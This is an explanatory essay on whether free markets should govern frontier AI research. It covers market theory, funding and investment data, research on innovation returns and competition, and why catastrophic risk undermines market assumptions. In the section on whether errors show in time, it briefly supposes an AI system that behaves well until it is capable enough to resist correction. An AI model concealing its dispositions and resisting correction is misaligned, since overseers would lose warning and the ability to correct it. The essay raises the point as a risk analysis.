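# Should the free market govern AI research?

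## What is the free market model, and how far does AI research follow it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research means designing, training and testing computer systems to do tasks that people use their intelligence for, such as writing software or proving a theorem. Universities and public agencies did much of the early work on AI methods. Today a fairly small group of companies builds the most capable systems with private money, and these companies mostly do not need a government's permission to start.

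People in economics and public policy disagree about whether this should continue. Supporters point to competing private firms' record of producing technology and see no reason to treat AI as an exception. Many opponents accept that record but deny that it carries over to a technology whose developers could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including people who never bought the product or owned shares in the company.

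### The parts of the model

Advocates define a free market by consent. *Free Market Economy*, an entry in a libertarian encyclopedia, describes it as a network of voluntary exchanges in which each party expects to gain, because each could have refused. The entry treats secure private property as its main requirement.

The "free market model" below means research under all five of the following conditions. With a new kind of battery, for example, investors put up their own money (private capital). Anyone who can raise enough of it may start a battery company (free entry). No central body picks the design, so ten companies may try ten chemistries (decentralised choice). The company whose battery sells keeps the gain, and the others lose their investors' money and stop (profit and loss). Nobody needs a licence to begin, but courts step in afterwards if a company breaks a contract or injures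 someone (no prior permission).

A free market still needs a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), most theorists agree that markets depend on property rights and on courts that enforce contracts. Some think markets also need laws against cartels and monopolies, without which competition may not last.

### Markets, competition and races

Debate about AI often confuses markets with competition. A market is an institution in which people or organisations exchange goods and services, usually for money. Competition is rivalry for the best deal or the best result. Either can exist without the other. For example, a town's only water company sells in a market but has no competitors, and universities compete for prizes that are not for sale.

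A race is competition in which much of the reward depends on arriving before rivals. Two inventors seeking a patent on the same device are in a race, because the one who files a week late may get nothing. Bakeries on the same street compete without racing, since one that opens a year after the others can still earn a living if its bread is good. Races can also happen outside markets, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used public money to race to the Moon.

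The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses the "rat race", in which people compete for rank. For example, only a tenth of houses can be among the largest tenth, however much everyone builds, and the competition may never end.

Because of these differences, we can learn little from the market's long record of supplying good bread about how it would handle a contest in which a developer may lose by spending an extra month on testing. An objection to racing also isn't necessarily an objection to markets, because two governments could race just as hard as two companies.

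### Four terms from economics and risk analysis

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. For example, smoke from a wood stove may drift into a neighbour's bedroom. The neighbour took no part in the sale of the stove, so the consent that justifies the sale does not cover the smoke.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. It can still be bad for everyone involved. Suppose a village has two grocers and both open on Sundays. They sell no more over seven days than they would if both opened for six, and both would like the day off, but a grocer who closed alone would lose customers to the other, so both stay open.

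*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm to a whole society, up to human extinction, that is so large nobody can reverse it or compensate for it. A pedestrian's death in a car accident is irreparable in the same way on a smaller scale, because the driver cannot pay to undo it as they could with a dent in a parked car.

*Hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. An old boiler's hazard this winter is the rate at which boilers that have lasted as long break down. If the hazard stays at *h* per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − e^(−hT). At 1% a year, that is about 9.5% over ten years and 39% over fifty.

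### Who performs AI research

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them, or 91.6%. Universities alone built one, and companies and universities built five together. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the list, and its staff choose by hand which models count as notable, so the list covers the leading edge of the field rather than every model built.

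Most AI papers, by contrast, come from universities. Among AI papers from 2024 with a traceable affiliation, Stanford HAI credits universities with 68.1%, government institutions with 12.4% and companies with 11.5%. Companies' share of the 100 most-cited papers also fell, from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. AI research is therefore still mostly academic if the term means published ideas, but almost entirely commercial if it means building the most capable models. The debate over the free market is mainly about building those models.

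The companies at the centre of AI research are the *frontier labs*, which develop the most capable AI models. They do *capability research*, which makes models able to do more, and *safety research*, which makes models less likely to cause harm. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. But they use the same staff and computers, so a lab has to decide how to divide these resources between them.

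### Private money, profit and loss

Private capital is the part of the model that AI research follows most closely. Investors put $344.7 billion into private AI companies in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, according to Stanford HAI. The established technology companies spend more still. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their plans for capital spending in 2026 as they stood at the end of October:

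| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

In January the total had been about $640 billion. These sums cover all the companies' buildings and equipment, including data centres that serve paying customers, so they show the scale of investment in AI rather than a research budget.

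Investors in AI also face real losses. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day after its third-quarter results, erasing about $500 billion of market value. Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but total revenue and earnings fell short of forecasts and capital spending reached $51.4 billion. Microsoft beat its forecasts the same week and its shares rose.

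The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell to minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. (Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and capital spending.) The companies are borrowing to cover part of the shortfall.

So profit and loss do discipline companies, but investors were reacting to missed forecasts, heavy spending and slow growth in Google's search business. A share price reflects possible harm to outsiders only to the extent that someone could make the company pay for it or customers would leave because of it.

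### Free entry, up to a point

Starting an AI company is easy by historical standards. Stanford HAI counts 3,499 newly funded ones in 2025, about 71% more than in 2024. Starting a frontier lab is harder. In 2025, OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Together they accounted for 44% of the notable models released that year. Anthropic had seven and xAI five, and no other organisation had more than four.

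There is no agreed count of frontier labs, but between five and a dozen seems a fair estimate, depending on the definition. As a rough guide, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The first barrier for a newcomer is money. Of the 5,505 private funding rounds that Stanford HAI records for 2025, only 28 exceeded $1 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round. The second barrier is access to chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes virtually every leading AI chip. Stanford HAI finds high barriers at every layer of this supply chain, where a new entrant would need specialised equipment and decades of expertise. Even established companies face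 delays, and Chittum reports that Microsoft's finance chief blamed part of a spending shortfall on late deliveries of outside capacity.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code, so a newcomer has to rediscover much of what its rivals already know.

New companies can still enter the field. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI researchers founded, raised $2 billion in its first large round. A model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI's survey calls the two models' results comparable on several tests, but its own chart shows a large gap on at least one of them, a 2025 mathematics examination on which the OLMo 3 family scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%. Small teams can apparently get fairly close to the frontier at low cost, though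 reaching it first takes billions of dollars.

Concentration also weakens decentralised choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that corporations are typically organised internally as hierarchies rather than markets. When a handful of them do most of the frontier work, their managers decide which lines of research get chips and staff, so there are fewer independent choices about what to pursue than one would expect from the number of AI companies.

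### Where governments already intervene

AI research mostly follows the fifth part of the model, that no one needs prior permission. Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that most risk management at AI companies was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

Elsewhere governments are deeply involved, largely because of national rivalry and industrial policy. American export controls forbid the direct sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) explains, but they do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely. The controls block sales that buyers and sellers would otherwise make, and they partly determine who can work at the frontier of AI.

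Government subsidy moves AI research away from the free market model. Chinese "guidance funds", which the state sets up to earn a return and serve its own priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI between 2013 and 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. The periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but public money was clearly substantial. In March 2025 China announced a further state fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies.

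Governments that buy AI systems take part in the market like any other buyer, but a large enough order can steer research towards what the state wants and keep a favoured supplier in business.

### From no special rules to state control

AI research in late 2026 therefore only partly follows the free market model. Its funding is private, and many can enter the field at a small scale, but few can compete at the frontier. Governments regulate it lightly for safety and shape it heavily through industrial policy. Proposals for changing it differ in which of the five parts they would alter.

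| Position | What the government does | What it changes in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special rules | Applies the ordinary law of property, contract and injury | Nothing |
| Disclosure | Makes labs publish safety plans, report accidents or admit auditors | Little; outsiders learn more |
| Liability | Makes labs pay for the harm they cause, perhaps through compulsory insurance | Profit and loss, which now include harm to outsiders |
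| Agreed or legal limits | Permits or imposes a ceiling on certain work for all labs | Decentralised choice |
| Licensing | Requires approval before a lab trains or releases a very capable model | No prior permission, and in practice free entry |
| State control | Owns the frontier labs or directs their work | All five parts, at the frontier |

Liability stays closest to the free market model, since it leaves every decision to the companies and only makes them pay for the harm they cause. Its weakness is that a company may be *judgment-proof*, meaning it can't pay for the harm because the harm exceeds its assets.

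Limits rely on a *common rule*, which binds every competitor equally. Under a Sunday closing law, for example, neither of the two grocers loses customers to the other, and both get their day off. In AI, the usual purpose of such a rule would be *pacing*, or developing AI more slowly than is technically possible so that safety can catch up. A single lab can also pace itself, but it risks falling behind.

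People can choose among the rows without following their order. For example, someone may want strict liability but no licences, or licences for the few most capable models but no special rules for the thousands of smaller companies. Most positions in the debate belong to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a long tradition of qualified support for markets, in which politics sets the purposes and limits and firms do most of the work within them.

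How much a government should regulate also depends on how it handles missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

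## How much technological progress have markets produced?

The argument for markets combines a theory of why competing firms find new technology with measurements of who benefits when they do. The theory is persuasive and the measurements are impressive, but most of the measurements mix company-funded research with government-funded research. They therefore show that research is very valuable without showing how much of that value markets produced.

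### The case for markets

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, started from the fact that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among everyone in it. A farmer knows which field floods, and a shopkeeper knows which customers are about to move away. In Hayek's account, the dispute over economic planning is about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should each plan for themselves.

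Prices let many people coordinate. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce and its price rises, so its users economise on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek was writing about the use of resources in general, but his argument extends to research because hunches about what will work are scattered too, and even specialists are bad at ranking them. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) cites a study of a prominent venture capital firm by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, which found that the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted later returns. If investors with their own money at stake can't tell which start-ups will succeed, a ministry may do no better, so it makes sense to let many people try.

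The economist Joseph Schumpeter stressed the profit that goes to whoever brings an innovation to market first. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, by the think tank ITIF, applies his idea to medicines. Only 13.8% of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval in the United States, so the profit on a successful drug must also pay for the failures. On this view, temporarily high prices help fund drug development. William Baumol added that large firms in many industries compete more through new products than through price, and therefore treat research as a routine expense.

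Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends "permissionless innovation", the rule that nobody needs prior permission to innovate. He warns that rules based on worst-case scenarios also prevent best-case ones.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the boldest case for markets. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls free markets "the most effective way to organize a technological economy". It claims that technology can solve any material problem, and lists successes such as electric lighting and vaccines. Fortune (2023) quotes its forecast that AI and energy will become "too cheap to meter" and physical goods as cheap as pencils. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, so he stands to gain if governments accept this view, though that doesn't make it wrong.

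### From many bets to falling prices

Suppose again that ten companies try ten battery chemistries, and only one battery sells well. Its maker earns a large profit for a few years. Other manufacturers notice, study the battery and bring out their own versions. They have to undercut the original to win customers, so the price falls. By then the inventor has made some money, but most of the gain has gone to people who can store electricity for less.

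Each step can fail. If only two companies can afford to enter, the market tries fewer ideas. If a rescue keeps losing companies in business, they tie up staff and money that companies with better ideas could use. Strong patents or well-kept secrets delay imitation, which keeps prices high for longer.

The price of using AI has fallen unusually quickly. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index tracked the price of using a model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. In November 2022, processing a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $20. By October 2024, the cheapest equivalent model cost $0.07, a more than 280-fold drop.

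That figure probably overstates how far the real cost of an equally useful model has fallen. A small model can match an older one on a test and still be worse at other tasks, and a company with patient investors can sell below cost for a while. The figure also applies to a fixed level of ability, while customers who want the newest model keep paying more. But the fall would still be steep after a large correction, and competition between suppliers is a natural explanation for why customers benefited.

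### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from innovation goes to innovators. He looked at how far prices fell as productivity rose in American nonfarm businesses between 1948 and 2001. If a new process saves a dollar and the price falls by 93 cents, the innovator keeps seven cents. Nordhaus put the innovator's initial share at about 7% and judged that competition erodes this profit by about 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation, that leaves the innovator with about 2.2% of the total gain.

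Supporters of markets like this number. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) points out that society pays only $2.20 for every $100 of benefit, and mentions Nordhaus's suggestion that innovators accept so little because they are too optimistic. But the number can also support a case for subsidies, because a company that expects to keep only a small share of the benefit will pass over some projects that would be worth far more to the public than they cost.

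Economists have also compared the two returns directly. This is difficult because a company's research affects other companies in opposite ways, since they can learn from it but may also lose customers to it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by using patents to see which American firms worked on similar technology and sales to see which competed for the same customers. To isolate cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter how much a firm spends on research for reasons unrelated to how promising its ideas are. They found that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm. Research by smaller firms benefited others less, because those firms tended to work in technical niches.

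Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 listed firms and data up to 2015. Their calculation is short enough to set out:

- Return to society = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%
- Return to the firm = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6%

Here 2.345 is the typical firm's sales divided by its accumulated research spending. Research that is 1% higher raises the firm's own output by 0.015%, raises the output of firms with similar technology by 0.231%, and lowers competitors' market value by 0.086%. The factor of one half assumes that half of that loss is lost output and the rest is lower prices. So an extra dollar of accumulated research adds about 58 cents a year to the economy's output, and the firm that pays for it gets less than 14 cents.

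About ten of the 13.6 percentage points in the firm's return come from the last term, business taken from rivals. The public gains nothing from that part, so a firm's reason for doing research can be quite different from the public's reason for wanting it, even when both are strong.

The calculation assumes that all firms are equal in size and equally connected to each other, and that the estimated effects are causal. When Lucking and colleagues used only the variation that came from tax credits, the effect of other firms' research on a company's market value shrank by two thirds. The effect on productivity, which matters more for the return to society, held up.

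### What a dollar of research returns

Jones and Summers avoid tracing these links one by one. They imagine that the United States stops all research for a year and then resumes exactly the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending but reaches every later standard of living a year late. If research raises income by a fraction *g* each year, the discount rate is *r* and research costs a share *s* of national income, the benefit per dollar is:

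(*g* / *r*) / *s* = (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 ≈ 13.3

A permanent income gain of 1.8% is worth 36% of a year's income today, and the research behind it costs 2.7% of a year's income. That cost includes failed projects, so the method avoids the bias of studying only famous successes. But it assumes that research produces all productivity growth and that the benefits arrive immediately, so Jones and Summers also try other assumptions one at a time.

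| Assumption changed | Benefit per dollar of research |
| --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Growth also needs new equipment and buildings, which count as a cost | $4.0–5.3 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.5 |

Jones and Summers cautiously estimate that each dollar spent on innovation returns about $5 overall, and they think reasonable allowances for inflation or better health could raise that to $10 or $20. These are averages, and the next dollar might return less. They argue that it would probably still return a lot, partly because nobody can tell in advance which projects will be poor.

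This is excellent evidence for doing research, but weaker evidence for leaving it to markets. The 2.7% includes research in government laboratories and universities, and the method can't separate their contribution from that of companies. Nordhaus's figure has a similar limit, since productivity also rises when firms use publicly funded science. The two studies of firms come closest to measuring what private research contributes by itself. They support the view that private research is very valuable and that firms do too little of it.

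### Does more competition bring more innovation?

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994 and found that innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell. It measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by profit margins, on the reasoning that firms with strong rivals can't charge much above cost. Innovation peaked near the typical industry's level of competition, where profits after the cost of capital were about 5% of sales.

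In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the firms are in technology. When two firms have equally good technology, competition thins their margins and gives each more reason to invent something better. A firm that is far behind has less reason to try, because competition would erode its profit soon after it caught up. As competition grows, more industries end up with one leader and several discouraged followers, so the discouraging effect comes to outweigh the other.

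Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the Thatcher privatisations and the European single market, and found the same curve.

Later work gives reasons for caution. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) reanalysed the data with different methods and again found the upside-down U, but only by assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He also still worried about how well patents and margins measure innovation and competition. Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation* (2013), a study of American manufacturing, found a mildly negative relationship between the two.

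The evidence doesn't support a general rule that more competition leads to more innovation, or to less. Frontier AI labs are close rivals, so under Aghion and colleagues' theory, competition should encourage them to innovate. But British industry before 1995 is a poor guide to how strong that effect would be, and patents would miss much of what the labs now keep secret.

### Why markets underfund basic research

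Basic research aims to understand something without a particular product in mind. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained around 1960 why profit-seeking firms would do too little of it.

Nelson argued that the uses of basic research are unpredictable and often fall outside the business of the firm that paid for it. Jones and Summers give the example of general relativity, which turned out to be essential for satellite navigation and so for companies such as Uber. A taxi company in 1915 would have had no reason to fund Einstein's research. Similarly, research on bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs led to the gene-copying methods that the biotechnology industry relies on.

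Arrow added that knowledge is hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without hearing it, and no longer needs to pay after hearing it. Patents help with specific inventions but much less with general insights. Even if the seller could charge, the price would exclude some people who could have used the idea at no extra cost to anyone. Research is also risky, and a firm can't easily insure itself against a project that produces nothing.

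Delay makes all of this worse. According to Jones and Summers, a company's sales peak roughly three to six years after it spends money on research, while academic research takes about 20 years to affect industry. An investor who wants a 10% annual return values even a guaranteed dollar in 20 years at about 15 cents today.

Companies fund some basic research, especially large ones with many products, which are more likely to have a use for a surprising result. If firms do too little research, that is a reason to pay for more of it through grants or tax credits, not to control what firms do with their own money. Firms may also spend too much on research. Jones and Summers list duplicated projects and the taking of rivals' business among the reasons, and both are likely when firms are racing each other.

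### Did the state do the hard part?

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, goes further than Nelson and Arrow. She argues that governments have not only filled gaps left by markets but also acted as bold investors, funding the riskiest early stages of new technology before private money arrived. Her best-known example is the iPhone. Public agencies, often military ones, funded early work on the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies the iPhone uses. Apple combined them into a product and kept the profit.

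Two of the successes in Andreessen's manifesto fit her account better than his. The internet began as a US Defense Department project, and charitable foundations and governments paid for most of the plant breeding behind the Green Revolution.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey and the political theorist Alberto Mingardi reply that paying for an ingredient is different from creating the product. The officials who funded satellite positioning wanted to guide weapons and weren't planning to put maps on phones. Modern governments spend so much that some public money has gone into almost everything, including failures, which people seldom count. McCloskey and Mingardi also point out that the great rise in living standards began in the nineteenth century, when governments spent very little on research.

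Mazzucato and her critics are partly answering different questions. Her case is strongest on who paid the early costs, and theirs on who found uses for the technology. Neither side can easily show what would have happened without public funding. Private investors might have built something like the internet later, or several incompatible networks, or nothing comparable for decades.

### Who paid for modern AI

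AI is a useful test because its main steps are recent and well known.

The oldest step is the neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker during training. Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In 1986 three researchers, partly funded by the Navy, popularised back-propagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Private companies contributed too. Yann LeCun trained networks to read handwritten digits at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. But most investors lost interest for long periods, and public grants helped keep the research going at universities, notably in Canada.

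Fei-Fei Li's research group, first at Princeton and then at Stanford, built ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Public grants and company gifts supported the work, and the group hired people through an Amazon marketplace to label the photographs.

Graphics chips developed mostly through the market. Nvidia started in 1993 with venture capital and sold its chips to people who wanted better video games. Their purchases paid for years of improvement before anyone used the chips much for AI. Nvidia later released software, based partly on a doctoral project at Stanford, that let programmers use the chips for other calculations.

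These three steps came together in 2012, when a University of Toronto team used two gaming graphics cards to train a neural network on ImageNet and won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The method came largely from publicly funded science, the photographs from a university with public and private support, and the chips from a consumer market.

After that, most of the funding was private. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design in which a model weighs each word in a passage against the others. It built on a technique called attention that academics in Montreal had developed a few years earlier. Google made the paper public, so its rivals benefited too, which is the kind of spillover Bloom and colleagues measured. Large-scale training, the final step, needed more computing power than universities could afford. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, but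 by 2019 it had set up a company that could accept investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

This history supports Nelson and Arrow well. More than 50 years passed between the perceptron and the Toronto result, far longer than an ordinary investor would wait. It also supports part of Mazzucato's case, since public agencies paid for much of the early work. But the Navy wasn't trying to build today's chatbots, and governments also funded ideas that failed. In the 1980s Japan's government spent heavily on its Fifth Generation project to build computers that reason by formal logic, and the project fell well short of its commercial aims. The chips are the best example in favour of markets, because no planner in 1993 would have subsidised video games to advance AI.

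### What "markets drove most progress" can mean

Companies fund about three quarters of all research and development in the United States today, so the claim is true there if it is about who pays. It was false in the mid-1960s, when the federal government paid for about two thirds. Much of the companies' spending goes on improving products. Jones and Summers cite official figures showing that 63% of American research spending goes to product development and 17% to basic research, so companies' large share of the spending doesn't necessarily mean they produce a large share of the new ideas.

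The claim that markets produced the basic ideas behind new technology is doubtful in general and mostly wrong for AI before 2012. Universities did most of the basic AI research before then, and they relied heavily on public money.

The claim that markets produce technological progress is most convincing when it comes to turning ideas into products people can afford. Firms tried many designs, dropped the ones that didn't sell and copied the ones that did, and customers got nearly all the benefit. Governments have rarely done this well for consumer goods. In AI, companies developed the chips and the transformer, paid for training at scale, and then very quickly cut the price of a given level of ability.

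None of the measurements establishes the stronger claim that markets would have produced the same progress without public research, or would produce more if governments withdrew, and the gap between private and social returns is evidence against it. The record suggests that private competition is the best way we know to develop and spread technology once the basic science exists, and that it works better alongside public funding for the science. That is a strong reason to expect competing firms to make AI capable and cheap, but it leaves open whether they will also make it safe.

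## Which assumptions behind the market's record fail for catastrophic risk?

Many people go straight from "competing firms made technology better and cheaper" to "governments should leave AI to competing firms". The step between them needs at least five premises:

1. Those who cause losses bear them.
2. Errors show early, and people can correct them.
3. Buyers can judge what they buy.
4. Prices register danger in advance.
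5. Past technologies are a fair sample of future ones.

If all five assumptions hold for AI, we should expect competing firms to develop it about as well as they developed batteries or phones. A market can still work when one of them fails. For example, warranties protect buyers who can't judge a product for themselves. Catastrophic risk is harder to handle because it weakens all five at once.

### Who bears the losses

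Investors and managers are usually careful without any official telling them to be, because they would lose money or their jobs if their company failed or had to pay for an injury.

An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people with no stake in the lab that caused it, and the lab might not have enough money to compensate them.

Lab executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, which gives them a reason for care that a factory owner living upwind of his own smoke doesn't have. But they would weigh their own deaths against their own gains. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, points out that people in some professions accept a somewhat higher risk of death for higher pay. Mountaineers accept about a 1% chance of dying for less than a fortune and a place in history, and a founder might well accept similar odds to gain both. The founder would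 also be imposing that risk on eight billion other people.

Some libertarians conclude that labs owe those people money. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* argues that developers should immediately pay every citizen whose life they put at risk, and should stop if they can't afford to. If everyone on Earth accepted $100 a year, the bill would be about $800 billion, more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. The scheme is impractical, because nobody could collect eight billion consents and some people would refuse at any price. But it shows how much risk a lab could impose without paying for it, if the danger is as large as critics think.

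Benefits spill over too. Nordhaus found that innovators keep only about 2% of the gains from their innovations, so a lab ignores most of the good it might do for strangers as well as most of the harm. We can't tell from this premise alone whether labs take too much risk overall, because that depends on how large the harms and benefits are.

### Whether errors show in time

Companies in a market learn by trial and error. In 2016 some of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire, and within two months of launch the company had recalled and abandoned the model. The failure was expensive, but other phone makers could learn from it.

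Learning of this kind requires someone to be left afterwards to do it. Suppose a policy makes a society richer every year but also carries a 1% chance each year of destroying it. The chance of surviving *t* years is 0.99^*t*:

| Years | Chance of surviving |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |

In almost any year, the policy would look excellent. Its supporters could correctly point to a decade of growth without a disaster, but that record wouldn't show that the policy was safe.

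The market's good record comes almost entirely from cases where companies fail independently of one another. Suppose a hundred companies each have a 1% chance a year of going bankrupt, for unrelated reasons. After a century about 37 of them will still exist, newcomers will have replaced the others, and the economy will be fine. Now suppose the 1% chance is of a single accident that would destroy all hundred. There is a 37% chance that they all survive the century and a 63% chance that none do. The average number of survivors is 37 in both cases, but only in the first is anyone certain to be around to learn from the failures.

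Average income can also hide this. If the risky policy raises income by 5% a year until ruin, average income after a century is 48 times today's level, counting ruined societies as zero. A safe policy with 3% growth raises income to only 19 times today's level. The risky policy has the higher average even though nearly two thirds of the societies that chose it no longer exist.

These calculations assume that the hazard stays constant, and it may not. AI systems fail in small ways all the time, and developers fix many of the faults. If the 1% hazard halved every ten years, the chance of surviving the century would be about 87% rather than 37%. This is a good argument for releasing AI gradually and learning from each version.

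Learning from small failures helps prevent a large one only if they resemble it. Engineers can learn a lot about the next phone fire by studying the last one. But if an AI system behaved well until it was capable enough to resist correction, engineers would have had little warning from its earlier versions.

### What buyers can judge

People can tell whether their phone works, and they can rely on reviews or independent testers for what they can't check themselves. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body founded in the 1890s, because they wanted to know which electrical goods could cause house fires.

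A company that buys access to an AI model can check whether the model writes good software, but not whether training the next one might lead to disaster, and there is no agreed test that would rule this out.

Better information would help less than one might expect. Even if customers knew that a lab was taking a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, each would still get the full use of its model, and cancelling one subscription would barely change the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a general version of this problem, in which many people each gain from doing something slightly damaging and together devastate civilisation. His example is a hypothetical form of global warming much worse than the real one.

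Large customers such as banks and hospitals have more influence. They don't want a model that leaks their records or invents a diagnosis, so they give labs a reason to make models reliable. Some of that work also reduces the risk of catastrophe, but these customers press labs hardest to fix faults that would hurt them in particular.

### Could prices warn of extinction?

Prices can reflect danger that hasn't yet caused harm, as when an insurer charges more for a house on a flood plain. So it is reasonable to ask whether any price would change if investors expected AI to cause human extinction.

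Share prices are a poor measure of extinction risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that extinction would make every share worthless, whoever caused it. An AI company's high share price can therefore reflect only the futures in which humanity survives. Investors can't easily bet on extinction either, because they couldn't collect their winnings if it happened.

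Chow and colleagues suggest watching long-term real interest rates instead. (A real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation.) People save so that they can spend later. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save. If they expect to be enormously rich, they have little reason to. In both cases they lend less, so borrowers have to offer more. The standard formula is:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

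Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *σ* measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time, and *ρ* is how heavily they discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 13%.

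Actual rates were nowhere near that. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In an online post soon afterwards, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either financial markets were badly wrong or AI was unlikely to transform the world, for good or ill, within 30 to 50 years. ChatGPT was only a month old at the end of 2022, so the rate then is weak evidence of what investors believe now.

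Some evidence from people's behaviour supports the theory. Chow and colleagues cite a study of people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. But Chow and colleagues found "essentially zero" existing evidence on whether extinction risk moves interest rates.

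More recent data do not fit the simple theory, which predicts that faster AI progress should push yields up. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examined American government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus expecting general AI sooner.

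Taken literally, the theory would mean that the releases made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also list other explanations, such as AI shifting income to wealthy households that save more of it, and they say they can't tell from their data which is right. The pattern may also be fragile. After a correction for testing many bonds, the result for all releases together is statistically significant within 15 trading days but not within 30. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found a net effect of roughly zero after adding releases of open models, which anyone can download.

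Even a clear rise in rates would be hard to interpret. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, showed that "doom" and "bliss" affect asset prices identically, because investments no longer matter to anyone in either case. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found that rates could also rise if households expected their wealth to determine their share of AI's future income. Economists generally think that a disaster short of extinction lowers rates, because frightened people save more.

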